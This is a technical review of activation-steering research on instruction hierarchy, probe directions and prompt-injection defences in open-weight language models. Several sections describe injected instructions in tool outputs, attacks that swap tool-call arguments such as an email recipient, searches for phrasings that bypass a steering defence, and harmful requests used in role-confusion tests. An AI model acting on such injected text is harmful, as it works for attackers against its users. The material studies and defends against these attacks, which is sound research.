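Zeng started from the finding that models follow the majority's constraint more reliably than the system prompt's. If activations in social-consensus conflicts carry something that makes the model obey the higher-ranked constraint, adding it to the activations in a system-user conflict might make the model follow the system prompt more often. Zeng subtracted the average activation over system-user prompts from the average over social-consensus prompts, then added multiples of the difference to the output of the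 MLP block at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B.

The evaluation consists of case studies. One asks the model to name the capital of China, with one source asking for fewer than 5 words and the other for at least 30. When the system prompt asked for the short answer, the model wrote long sentences about Beijing at α = 2 and α = 5. At α = 8 it wrote "I'm excited and happy to provide a detailed answer!", which is shorter but doesn't name the capital. All five steered responses that Zeng prints for this prompt have at least 5 words, so none obeys the system prompt.

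In another case study, the sources give conflicting instructions about how often to use the word "like" in an explanation of linear regression. The table shows the effect of strong steering in both conflicts, for each assignment of the instructions to the sources.

| System demands | User demands | Effect of strong steering | Source it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| fewer than 5 words | at least 30 words | shorter response | system |
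| at least 30 words | fewer than 5 words | shorter response | user |
| "like" at least 10 times | "like" less than twice | 20 uses | system |
| "like" less than twice | "like" at least 10 times | 339 uses | user |

Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following regardless of which role gave the instruction. But the vector might also push the model towards short or repetitive text whatever the instructions. The response that used "like" 339 times, for example, mostly repeats the phrase "I's like a genius". Adding the vector to prompts with no instruction about length or keywords would help separate these explanations. If the answers still became shorter, that effect would not depend on an instruction.

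To check whether the effect was specific to the steering vector, Zeng also tried a random vector of the same length. At high α, the random vector also shortened responses when the system prompt asked for the short answer. With the instructions swapped, responses stayed at about one word at every α. In a summary of the work, Zeng reports that random steering also increased compliance. Some of the effect may therefore come from any sufficiently large disturbance.

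Steering changed the activations by a large amount. Zeng did not scale the vector to length 1, so α = 1 moves an activation by the distance between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt. At α = 8, where the text begins to break down, the shift is eight times that distance.

Mild steering could also work against the system prompt. When the system prompt required French and the user asked for a blog post in English, the unsteered model apologised in English and then wrote the post in French. The steered model only offered, in English, to write a post in French. This response contains no blog post and does not obey the system prompt, though Zeng describes it as a compromise between the two instructions.

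### Averaging four probes

Balp-Straffon and colleagues ran a much larger test on the same model. They chose four conflicts: JSON against plain English, bulleted against numbered lists, past against present tense, and "Hello" against "Greetings" as the opening word. Running each conflict with both assignments gave eight cells of 96 prompts each, so they tested every combination of direction and strength on 768 responses.

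They trained a separate logistic regression probe for each conflict at layer 12 and averaged the four directions, scaling the result to length 1:

v = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄) / ‖w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄‖.

They added αv to the layer's output throughout generation. The table gives the system compliance rate among coherent responses.

| Strength α | System compliance rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.132 |
| 5 | 0.395 |
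| 6 | 0.456 |
| 7 | 0.530 |

The curve levels off above α = 7, and many responses are repetitive by α = 10. The steady rise up to α = 7 is more convincing than a good result at one strength, because a lucky result would probably stand out from its neighbours.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also tried steering each activation to the same projection T:

h' = h + (T − v·h)v.

With T = 2, this moves an activation whose projection is −1 by 3, but one whose projection is 1 by only 1. At a matched strength, the method reached 0.522, almost the same as adding a fixed amount. *ARGUS* similarly varies how much it adds. After the first token, it adds just enough to move the activation across its probe's boundary, to a distance typical of responses that follow the user.

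At α = 5, steering with the mean of the probes' directions gave a rate of 0.395, much higher than the 0.11 to 0.26 from any single probe's direction. These rates cover all four conflicts, though, so a single probe might work well on its own conflict and do little for the others.

The mean could therefore combine four directions, each specific to one conflict, without containing any shared signal for "the system wins". If the four directions were perpendicular and equally long, adding their mean at α = 5 would move the activation by 2.5 along each of them. To test for a shared signal, researchers could average three of the probes and use that mean to steer the model on the fourth conflict. If this worked, it would be hard to explain by separate effects specific to each conflict.

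The paper reports no trials with a random vector. The weaker directions partly make up for this, because they show that not every steering vector of this size helps. The JSON probe's direction left the rate at 0.113, slightly below the baseline, and the covariance-corrected direction reached only 0.156, although it separated the two outcomes best. But a few selected directions don't show what random ones would do, and Zeng's random vector did have an effect.

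### Counting only coherent responses

A checker can give a meaningless label when steering breaks the text. In one setting, Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered with a probe trained on all the conflicts together, and 98.3% of the responses were repetition loops. The raw system compliance rate was still 0.276, about twice the baseline. At that rate, about 212 of the 768 responses counted as compliant, but only 13 of the 768 were not loops, so at least 199 of the 212 were loops. A loop can pass a checker that only requires something to be absent, such as past-tense verbs.

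Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore used a set of rules to label the quality of each response, and computed

genuine system compliance = coherent responses that obey the system / all coherent responses.

This removes the loops, but it can hide the damage steering does. Suppose steering breaks 700 of 768 responses, and 40 of the remaining 68 obey the system. The genuine rate is then 0.59, although only 5% of the trials produced a coherent response that obeys the system. Also reporting the rate over all 768 responses would make the damage visible.

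The results at α = 7 suggest that the filter affected some cells more than others. Six of the eight cells had rates above 0.65, with four of them given as 0.97, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.67. The other two stayed near zero. If every cell had the same number of coherent responses, the pooled rate would be at least

(0.97 + 0.95 + 0.85 + 0.67 + 0.65 + 0.65 + 0 + 0) / 8 ≈ 0.59,

which is higher than the reported 0.530. Both figures can be correct if the cells with high compliance kept fewer coherent responses than the cells with low compliance.

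For example, suppose all 192 responses in the two unsuccessful cells were coherent, but only 65 of the 96 responses in each of the other six cells were. With an average compliance of 0.79 in those six cells, the pooled rate would be about 0.53, but only about 40% of all 768 responses would be coherent and follow the system instruction. The paper doesn't give the number of coherent responses in each cell, so the true share could be higher or lower.

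### The swapped-assignment test

The eight cells also show whether steering helps the system instruction or favours a particular output.

| System demands | User demands | System compliance rate at α = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| plain English | JSON | 0.85 |
| JSON | plain English | at the floor |
| present tense | past tense | 0.95 |
| past tense | present tense | at the floor |
| bulleted list | numbered list | 0.97 |
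| numbered list | bulleted list | above 0.65 |
| "Greetings" | "Hello" | 0.67 |
| "Hello" | "Greetings" | above 0.65 |

Balp-Straffon and colleagues attribute the two failures to a limit of the direction. Another explanation, which they don't propose, also fits the table. In the JSON and tense conflicts, the vector may push towards plain English and away from the past tense. This would explain why the system wins when it asks for plain English but the user still wins when the system asks for JSON.

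A probe trained to predict the winner could easily learn such a direction if the unsteered model follows the system instruction mainly when that instruction is to use plain English. Balancing the number of system and user wins doesn't prevent this.

There are other possible explanations. Strong steering might prevent the model from producing valid JSON, which a single syntax error can break. That wouldn't explain the tense conflict, since writing in the past tense doesn't require exact syntax. Both failures would make sense if the vector weakened the user's instruction without strengthening the system's, because the model would then fall back on its usual style, which for most questions is plain prose in the present tense.

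The list and opening-word conflicts are better evidence that steering can change which instruction the model follows. If the vector only made bulleted lists more likely, it would raise the rate of following the system instruction in one assignment and lower it in the other, but the rate was high in both. The vector's effect must therefore depend on the instructions in the prompt.

The effect of steering could still depend on the order of the instructions rather than their source, since the system message always comes first. Researchers could check this by steering the benchmark's prompts that have both instructions in the user message. If the same vector made the first instruction win there too, the effect would depend on order and not on the system role.

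Balp-Straffon and colleagues also give an example of steering the opposite way. The system asks for plain English and the user for JSON, and the unsteered model writes a JSON object with one key. At α = −5, it writes a more elaborate, nested object. They take this as evidence that the direction works both ways, but the unsteered model was already following the user, and a vector that simply promoted JSON would have the same effect.

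Negative steering would be more informative when the system instruction is to use JSON and the user's is to use plain English. If negative α favours the user, as it is supposed to, the response would stay in plain English, but if it pushes towards JSON, the model would follow the system instruction instead.

Another problem with the tense conflict result is that the checker accepts some future-tense text as present tense. In one example, the system asks for the present tense, the user asks for the past tense, and the question is how to save money. At α = 5, the model gave no advice and wrote a series of sentences beginning "You will not be able to", and the checker counted this as following the system.

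Balp-Straffon and colleagues call this a recurring failure at higher steering strengths, but don't say how many of the successes it accounts for. If that cell held an eighth of the coherent responses and none of its successes were real, the overall rate would fall from 0.53 to about 0.41. That is still three times the baseline, so the checker's errors wouldn't explain the whole effect.

### Steering against injected instructions

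One practical use of steering is to stop a model from obeying instructions that are injected into a tool's output and conflict with the user's. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) built a vector for this purpose in each of five open-weight models. Each vector comes from pairs of episodes that differ only in whether the model follows an instruction embedded in the tool output. The vector is the average activation over the embedded instruction's tokens when the model followed the instruction, minus the average when it resisted.

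The defence subtracts this vector from every token of tool output while the model reads the prompt:

h' = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖.

Here d is the direction, and σ is the standard deviation of the activations' projections onto d in the fitting data. The formula rescales the result so that the activation keeps its original length. The same value of α gives shifts of different sizes in different studies. In Llama-3.1-8B, α = 5 is a shift of five standard deviations for Russinovich, five times the distance between two averages for Zeng, and five units of activation for Balp-Straffon and colleagues.

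Russinovich accepted a direction only if subtracting it made the model follow fewer injected instructions and adding it made the model follow more. The second requirement matters because damaging the model can also stop attacks. For example, a model that can no longer write a working tool call can't send an attacker's email.

Adding the direction raised the rate of followed injections from 0.135 to 0.558 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.62 to 0.83 in GLM-4.5-Air. The rate also rose by 0.14 in Qwen3-30B and by between 0.11 and 0.22 in gpt-oss-20b. Gemma-4-31B already followed every injection in this test, so its rate could not rise. Random vectors of matched size did not raise the rate in any of the controls. This is good evidence that the chosen directions affect whether these models follow injected instructions.

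The defence lowered the success rate of attacks not used for fitting from between 0.21 and 1.00, depending on the model and the type of attack, to between 0.00 and 0.17. Russinovich also checked that steered models did not simply stop acting.

It is less clear whether the direction represents the source of an instruction. The injected instruction is always in the tool output and never swaps places with the user's. The fitting data also vary how authoritative the injected instruction sounds, from no framing to an explicit claim to override earlier instructions. The direction could therefore reflect forceful wording, or how strongly any text acts as an instruction. Subtracting it from the user's tokens would help test this. If the model then ignored the user too, the direction would not be specific to tool output.

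When Russinovich searched for phrasings that could get past the defence, 3 of 18 attempts to take over the agent succeeded, and for one type of attack the search found blandly worded instructions that still worked. This fits the idea that wording matters. A related experiment, *steering role confusion*, instead uses a vector meant to move injected text from the tool role towards the user role.

The defence was weaker against attacks that keep the tool call the user wanted but change one of its arguments, such as the address an email goes to. It resisted only 13 of 18 such attacks in one test. In these cases, Russinovich's probes could detect whether the model would use the attacker's value only once it was writing the argument, not at the positions examined before generation. A model may therefore settle some conflicts after it starts responding, when steering the prompt can't always affect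 them. Steering during generation didn't solve the problem either.

*Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?* also reports that a single steering vector makes models more likely to keep to the original instruction when a prompt contains an injected one. According to the abstract, which gives no effect sizes, the vector significantly reduces successful attacks and preserves general instruction following. Swapping the original and injected tasks would help test whether the vector represents which task came from the attacker. If it does, it should favour whichever task is the original. Zeng and colleagues instead change which instruction the model follows by editing the cached values that attention heads read.

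### Steering towards an answer instead of a source

Some steering vectors are almost guaranteed to change the answer. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (Zhang, Qin and Chen, 2026) studied conflicts between sensor readings and a user's claim, such as when a motion sensor shows that the user is walking but the user claims to be sitting. The model chooses among four answers labelled A to D. These conflicts are between pieces of evidence rather than instructions, but they raise the same question of which source the model follows.

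With raw numerical readings from motion sensors, all four models almost always sided with the user. Across the tasks used for steering, Zhang and colleagues added a vector pointing towards the correct answer in 802 cases where a model had chosen the wrong one. This corrected 80.2% of the answers, while random vectors corrected none.

The random control shows that the choice of direction matters, but not that the direction represents trust in the sensor. Zhang and colleagues built the vector by taking the correct letter's output vector and subtracting the output vector of the user's answer letter, apart from a small geometric correction. A letter's score is the dot product of its output vector and the final activation, so adding this difference to the activation raises the correct letter's score relative to the user's, whatever the prompt contains.

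Suppose the output vectors for A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the final activation is (1, 3). Leaving out the rescaling step, A scores 1 and B scores 3, so the model outputs B. Adding 2 × (1, −1) changes the activation to (3, 1), and the model outputs A. This works whether A is the sensor's answer, the user's answer or a random guess. The researchers also had to know the correct answer to choose the vector for each case. A vector for "trust the sensor" would have to work without anyone first specifying which letter matches the sensor's answer.

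The user's claim changes the model's activations. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed the part of that change that affects the scores of the four answers. On the motion-sensor tasks, accuracy rose from at most 1.6% to between 4.7% and 30%, while removing equally large random components had no effect. This is closer to a test of the source, since the removed component comes from the user's text. But removing it only cancels the claim's effect on the answer, so the result doesn't show that the model represents the user as more trustworthy than the sensor.

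### Side effects

A vector that makes the right instruction win can still make the response worse. In one example from Balp-Straffon and colleagues, the system prompt tells the model to open with "Hello" and the user tells it to open with "Greetings". The unsteered response opens with "Greetings" and explains photosynthesis in about 400 words. The steered response opens with "Hello", says it can't engage in conversation, and then gives a much shorter explanation. The checker looks only at the opening word, so it counts the steered response as a success.

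*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) calls this kind of loss oversteering, in which emphasising an instruction lowers the overall quality of the text. It argues that many methods are prone to this because they steer the same way throughout generation, and proposes adjusting the steering strength at each step.

Other side effects appear only on different prompts. Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered only conflict trials, so they don't show whether the steered model would still obey a user request compatible with the system prompt. Russinovich tested ordinary tasks and found that steered models kept 93 to 100% of their performance, but lost more on some tasks that required reasoning about the steered tool output.

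Steering can also create weaknesses that tests of ordinary performance miss. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), steering reduced unnecessary refusals and largely preserved the models' general abilities and their safety on harmful requests. But it consistently made them easier to jailbreak, even when the method controlled for refusal behaviour.

An intervention can also appear to correct the balance between two sources when it mostly removes the influence of both. Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce the user's influence by blending activations at selected layers with those from a prompt that contained neither the sensor data nor the user's claim. On the motion-sensor tasks, accuracy rose from at most 1.6% to 21.9–27.5%, but guessing among the four possible answers would give 25%. When the prompt contained only sensor data, the same intervention lowered accuracy from 28.6–40.5% to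 23.0–29.0%. The blending seems to have removed useful sensor information along with the user's claim.

A steering vector may also stop working when the prompt changes. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?*, presented at an ICML 2026 event, reports that adding neutral instructions to a harmful request makes many models less likely to refuse it. In Qwen3-1.7B, a vector built from prompts without such instructions could not restore refusal once they were added, but vectors related to instructions rather than refusal could. A vector built from one set of conflict prompts therefore needs to be tested on prompts with additional, compatible instructions, which most real system prompts contain.

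## Why can the direction that reads best steer badly?

In Balp-Straffon and colleagues' steering experiment, the covariance-corrected direction was the best at separating system wins from user wins. But steering with it raised the system compliance rate only from 0.132 to 0.156, far less than steering with the mean of four logistic regression probes did.

A likely reason is that some of a probe's weights pick up the signal while others cancel noise, so steering along the probe's direction changes both the signal and the noise in the activation. This explains much of the weak steering with accurate probes in other experiments, but it doesn't fully explain this result.

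### A probe that cancels noise

Let d be the mean activation when the system instruction wins minus the mean when the user instruction wins, and let S be the within-class covariance matrix. The covariance-corrected probe reads activations along S⁻¹d.

Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the class averages are (1, 0) for system wins and (−1, 0) for user wins, so d = (2, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The corrected direction is proportional to (1, −0.9).

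The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so it can't predict the winner on its own. But it shares most of the first coordinate's noise, so subtracting 0.9 times the second from the first removes most of that noise. The gap between the class averages stays at 2, while the standard deviation within each class falls from 1 to about 0.44. If the data are bell-shaped, accuracy rises from 84% to 99%.

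Adding d to the average user-win activation gives (1, 0), the average system-win activation. Moving the first coordinate just as far along the corrected direction gives (1, −1.8), because the second coordinate falls by almost as much as the first rises. In system wins where the first coordinate is 1, the second is normally close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.44. A value of −1.8 is about four standard deviations away, even though neither coordinate is extreme by itself.

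Whether this makes steering worse depends on how the later layers use the activation. If they use only the first coordinate, a step of length 1 changes their output by 1 along d and by 0.74 along the corrected direction. If they cancel noise as the probe does, with weights (1, −0.9), the same step changes their output by 1 along d and by 1.35 along the corrected direction, so the corrected direction steers better. So when an accurate probe's direction steers badly, the later layers may be using the activations differently from the probe, or the unusual combination of values may be disrupting them.

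### Reading weights and signal patterns

The same distinction matters in brain research. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish extraction filters from activation patterns. Extraction filters are the weights used to read a signal out of the data, while activation patterns show how strongly the signal appears in each measurement channel.

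In a simple example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second channel records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). Someone who read these weights as a map of where the brain signal is would wrongly conclude that it is present in both channels. That mistake doesn't matter for a brain-computer interface, which only has to read the signal, but it matters a lot to a surgeon deciding where to cut. Steering is closer to the surgeon's problem because it changes the model's activations instead of only reading them.

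For a single linear probe with weights w, Haufe and colleagues show that the pattern is proportional to

Cw,

where C is the covariance of all the activations, with both classes together. In the two-coordinate example with equally common classes, C has entries 2 and 0.9 in its first row and 0.9 and 1 in its second. Multiplying it by (1, −0.9) gives (1.19, 0), which points along d. The same conversion turns any exact covariance-corrected probe back into the difference of means. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) applies the distinction to concept directions in neural networks.

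A pattern shows only what varies with the label, though, so d can still mix the winner with the output format.

### Tests in language models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the best probe is also the best steering direction in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They built a series of directions between the corrected direction and the difference of means:

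w(λ) ∝ (S + λI)⁻¹d,

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ applies nearly the full correction, and a very large λ gives almost exactly d. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension.

A direction can seem to steer better just because it is applied more strongly. To prevent this, they compared all directions at strengths that produced the same side effect, measured by how much steering changed the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences.

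For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had λ between τ and 3τ. Their AUC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for d. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to d.

Sadeghi and Becker also predicted the steering effects from geometry. If only the part of a push along d matters, a direction's effect relative to d's should equal its cosine with d multiplied by how much harder one can push along it for the same side effect. The table gives this relative effect at λ = τ. A value of 1 means the direction steers as well as d. For the last column, they matched the texts used to find the direction more closely to the steering prompts.

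| Concept and model | Predicted | Measured | Measured, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.33 | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

In Llama and Qwen, a direction that read truthfulness very well had at most about 30% of the steering effect of d. On sentiment it seemed to do much better, but most of that advantage disappeared with matched texts.

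Gemma's 1.30 is an exception, mainly because d lost about two thirds of its effect when the texts changed. So the difference of means is not always the best steering direction, and the best one can depend on the prompts. In all six cases, steering worked best in the region the geometry predicted, but the effects on sentiment were larger than predicted, so movement perpendicular to d can matter too.

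Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found a similar split in Llama-3.1-8B for two of three behaviours. On data unlike the training set, logistic regression was best at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, while the difference of means was best at steering. For sycophancy, a difference-of-means probe detected best and a form of logistic regression steered best. But the best sycophancy detector used only the last token, and Bajwa and Poesio did not steer with its direction, so the reversal may come from the choice of tokens.

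The main measure of steering was the model's yes-or-no answer when asked whether a transcript showed the behaviour. On unfamiliar high-stakes conversations, the strongest difference-of-means steering moved this answer by 1.34 times the normal gap between the classes, but it barely changed how the model continued the conversations. So a change in what a model reports about a text is weak evidence that steering will change which instruction it follows.

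### Three nearly perpendicular probes

The three directions in Balp-Straffon and colleagues are much further apart than those in the two-coordinate example. Averaged over layers, their absolute cosines are:

- 0.022 between the difference of means and the corrected direction
- 0.069 between the difference of means and logistic regression
- 0.296 between the corrected direction and logistic regression

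A hyperplane has only one normal direction, so the three probes must draw different boundaries, although Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe their directions as different normals to the same separating hyperplane. The boundaries can still agree on most trials. Even perpendicular directions can give similar readings when the activations are correlated. In the two-coordinate example, readings along the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a correlation of 0.9 within each class. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) therefore takes the covariance into account when comparing probes.

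The cosine can be much higher. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the cosine between the logistic regression direction and the difference of means averaged 0.80 to 0.99 for compassion and honesty in two models. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) argues that the difference of means and the corrected direction should be similar unless within-class variance is extremely uneven. A cosine as low as 0.022 between them requires the largest variance in the matrix used for the correction to be at least about 8,000 times the smallest.

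Some of this unevenness may come from estimating the covariance with too little data. In Llama-3.1-8B, the covariance matrix is 4,096 by 4,096. If the corrected probe used the same 5,000 trials as the logistic regression, some directions would show almost no variance by chance, and the correction would give them very large weights. Balp-Straffon and colleagues regularised the covariance with a value of only 10⁻⁶.

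Sadeghi and Becker found that τ was about 0.01 in the same model. If the variance on conflict prompts is similar, a regularisation strength of 10⁻⁶ is only about τ/10,000, far below the range where steering worked best in their experiments. Stronger regularisation might therefore produce a better steering vector from the same trials.

The corrected direction may also have steered so weakly because its cosine with d is low. At a cosine of 0.022, a push of length 5 moves the activation only 0.11 along d. But the same push along the logistic regression direction moves it only about 0.35 along d, and the mean of four such probes tripled compliance at that strength. The four probes may lie closer to d at layer 12 than the reported averages suggest. If they don't, they must change the response mainly through something other than d.

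In the two-coordinate example, d steers better than the corrected direction if the later layers read only the first coordinate, but worse if they cancel noise as the probe does. Steering with both directions on conflict trials would help show which case is closer to how the model works. However, Balp-Straffon and colleagues report no steering with the plain difference of means.

### Why averaging probes may help

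Averaging can strengthen whatever several probes have in common. Suppose each of four unit directions has a cosine of 0.5 with a shared direction s, and their remaining parts are perpendicular to s and to one another:

wᵢ = 0.5s + 0.866uᵢ.

The four probes sum to 2s + 0.866(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄), which has length √7, so the cosine between their average and s is 2/√7, or about 0.76. A push of length 5 along one probe moves the activation 2.5 along s and 4.3 along that probe's own part uᵢ. A push of the same length along the average moves it 3.8 along s and 1.6 along each uᵢ.

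*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) averages directions from different models to reduce noise specific to each model.

This would explain why the mean probe worked if the four probes shared a signal for "the system wins". The cosines between the probes would help show whether they share anything, since each pair would have a cosine of 0.25 in the example but 0 if the probes were perpendicular. A positive cosine wouldn't prove that they share this signal, because they might share weights that cancel the same noise, and averaging would strengthen those too.

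Averaging also doesn't explain why the probe trained on all the conflicts together failed. Balp-Straffon and colleagues report that its direction was close to the mean of the four probes, yet it steered worse and had almost no effect in matched tests. They don't report the cosine between the two directions. If it were 0.9, a push of length 7 along this probe would move the activation 6.3 along the mean direction. The mean probe's results suggest a compliance rate of about 0.48 at that strength, so the part of the push perpendicular to the mean direction would have to undo most of the effect.

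Balp-Straffon and colleagues suggest that a few conflicts with large activation differences dominated this probe, so it steered the others inefficiently. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require steering each conflict at equal strength and reporting the cosine.

### Vector length and unusual activations

A good direction can fail because the vector is too short. Im and Li (2025) give an example in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* where a classifier's weights point roughly the right way but form a vector much shorter than the shift needed to move between the classes.

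Vector length may also have affected the comparison by Bajwa and Poesio. They scaled each vector so that a strength of 1 would move the average activation without the behaviour onto the average with it. Only d can do this exactly. A vector in any other direction can be scaled only to match d's projection onto that direction, so a vector with a cosine of 0.1 to d would be a tenth as long as d. If they scaled the vectors this way, some of the logistic regression probe's weakness came from its short vector.

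Adding too long a vector can push activations outside the range that later layers normally receive. In Sadeghi and Becker, activations at layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B had a length of about 10. If activations on conflict prompts at layer 12 are about as long, the mean probe's best strength, α = 7, adds a vector about 70% as long as the activation. At α = 10, where repetition became severe, the added vector would be about as long as the activation.

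*Why Steering Works* (2026) models this kind of damage by assuming that normal activations lie near a curved surface and that outputs become less reliable as steering moves activations away from it. But the size of a push isn't enough to predict the damage. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compared pushes that changed the activation's length and angle by nearly the same amounts. Steering with one combination of features produced placeholder text far more often than steering in random directions did.

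With small pushes, Sadeghi and Becker could push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along the directions that read best as along d before reaching the same side effect. One might expect the corrected direction to do more damage than d for a push of the same length, since it favours directions in which activations normally vary little. In the much stronger steering by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, the corrected direction did cause refusals and repetition. Comparing the corrected direction with d on conflict trials at several equal levels of side effect would show whether its poor result came from the direction itself or from the damage done by pushing so hard.

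## When does an intervention show that the model uses a direction?

Steering can change which instruction a model follows, but the model might never use the steered direction when nobody interferes with it. Experiments that change activations can support three different claims about a direction v:

| Claim | Experiment it needs |
|---|---|
| Adding v can produce the behaviour | Add αv in runs where the behaviour doesn't normally occur |
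| Removing v prevents the behaviour | Remove the part of each activation along v in runs where the behaviour normally occurs |
| v carries the effect in ordinary runs | Swap only the part along v between two ordinary runs that behave differently |

An accurate probe does not show that the model uses the direction the probe finds. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) found that probes could tell instructions from data even when the pairing of role and format was reversed between training and testing. But it treats a link between the probe's direction and successful attacks only as a reason to run an intervention.

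### Adding, removing and swapping

To remove a direction of length 1, researchers replace each activation h with

h' = h − (v·h)v,

which sets its projection onto v to zero. Zero isn't always a neutral value. Suppose the projections are about 10 when the user wins and 12 when the system wins. Removing v then gives every activation a projection that neither outcome produces, and the behaviour might change for that reason alone. Setting every projection to 11 would be a fairer test.

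Adding v can work even if the model normally relies on something else. Removing it can fail even if the model normally relies on it, because other components may make up for the loss. To find out whether v carries the effect in ordinary runs, researchers can instead give one run the projection from another:

h' = h + (v·h(donor) − v·h)v.

Suppose a firmer system prompt raises the system compliance rate from 20% to 60%. Researchers could keep the weaker prompt but swap in the projections onto v from runs with the firmer one. If compliance rose to 50%, the swap would have reproduced 30 of the 40 percentage points. They could also keep the firmer prompt and swap in the projections from the weaker one. If compliance then fell to 30%, the two results together would suggest that most of the effect goes through v. If neither swap changed compliance, the wording would not be affecting the model through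 v, even if a much larger push along v changed the response.

The steering experiments of Balp-Straffon and colleagues support only the claim that adding a vector can produce the behaviour, because neither of their steering methods reproduces the difference between two ordinary runs of the model.

### Positive and specificity controls

An intervention that doesn't change the model's behaviour is informative only if the same setup could have detected a change. A positive control checks this with an intervention that should change the behaviour. An intervention that does change the behaviour needs a specificity control, such as a random vector of the same length, because a large enough disturbance in a random direction can also change a response.

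| Chosen direction | Control | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Positive control also has no effect | Nothing, because the setup may be too weak |
| No effect | Positive control has an effect | Evidence against this direction, at this place and strength |
| Effect | Random vector has the same effect | Any disturbance of this size may be enough |
| Effect | Random vector has no effect | The effect depends on the direction |

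A random vector is a fairly easy control to beat because most random directions have little to do with anything the model computes. A vector that made the model more obedient in general would also beat it. Comparing several meaningful directions is a stricter test. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) compared vectors for six occupational roles. In a Qwen model, steering towards a role raised the score on that role's own criteria by 24.7 points more than it raised the average score on the other five. A judge picked the steered role in 36.9% of answers, compared with 17.0% without steering, and random vectors had no clear effect. The same method worked only weakly in a Llama model.

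*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison by removing directions. Its prompts include a wrong answer attributed to either an outside source or the user. In Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS and OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction mainly reduced agreement with the source, while removing the user direction mainly reduced agreement with the user. In GPT-OSS, removing the source direction also made the model agree slightly more with the user's wrong answers, so the removal can't have simply made the model more accurate.

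In OLMo-2, removing a third direction, the one for the assistant, reduced agreement with the source about as much as removing the source direction did. The study therefore makes no causal claim about that model. If a random vector had been the only control, this problem might have gone unnoticed.

Changing the sign of α is another useful check. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a direction separated two kinds of gambling prompt, including newly written ones. Steering along it changed the model's bets only slightly, with a median change of zero, and steering the opposite way didn't clearly reverse the effect.

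### Two inconclusive tests of role confusion

Ye and colleagues claim that a model obeys injected text because it mistakes the text for the words of a trusted source. Mogford tested this in gpt-oss-20b by steering along the probe's direction for reasoning. If perceived role causes compliance, making plain text seem like the model's own reasoning should make attacks succeed more often.

The test used 16 harmful requests, each with an argument for compliance written either in the model's reasoning style or in plainer language. Steering changed the probe's CoTness reading but not the success rate. The plain versions succeeded only 25% of the time even when steering raised their CoTness to about 0.93, compared with 75% for the reasoning-style versions. A random vector changed neither the reading nor the behaviour.

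At first this looked like evidence that the model doesn't act on what the probe measures. Mogford then ran a positive control using a vector from the average activation in refused attacks to the average in successful ones. Pushing the plain versions towards compliance lowered their success rate from 0.25 to 0.19, a difference of one request out of 16. Pushing the reasoning-style versions towards refusal lowered theirs from 0.75 to 0.62, a difference of two requests.

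Mogford therefore had no evidence that the setup could change compliance at all, and withdrew the conclusion. Steering might still work in this model, because the control vector may have been poor. If it came from the same small set of prompts, much of it could be noise, and it would also mix compliance with style, since most of the successful attacks used the reasoning style. A vector already known to change compliance on other prompts would have been a better positive control.

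Mogford next tried activation patching, replacing the activations of the reasoning-style text with those of its plain version at layers 8, 12 and 16. The success rate fell from 0.75 to 0.25. The outcome changed for 10 of the 16 requests, so nine attacks must have stopped working and one started. If the patch had no systematic effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

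This patch passed the positive control but replaced far more than the perceived role. The two versions use different words, so each patched position received the activations of another word as well as another style. To isolate the role, Mogford swapped only the four dimensions that the role probes use. At its normal size, this swap was too small to affect success much. Enlarging the swap reduced success, but an equally large change in four random dimensions reduced it about as much. A random change as large as the full patch also reduced success as much as the patch did.

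With only 16 requests, the test can't rule out a moderate effect that is specific to the role dimensions, but it gives no evidence of one. Mogford concludes that the attacks failed because the activations left the region where these attacks work, not because they reached the region for plain text.

An intervention can stop an attack simply by damaging the model's computation. Patching reasoning-style activations into the plain version would be more informative, because a random disturbance is much less likely to make the model carry out a request it would otherwise refuse.

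Some experiments of this kind pass their specificity controls. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) patched activations in Qwen3-4B and found that, at layer 24, activations from resisted attacks had a different effect from random ones. Patches before layer 19 rarely changed the outcome, although a probe could detect an attack at much earlier layers.

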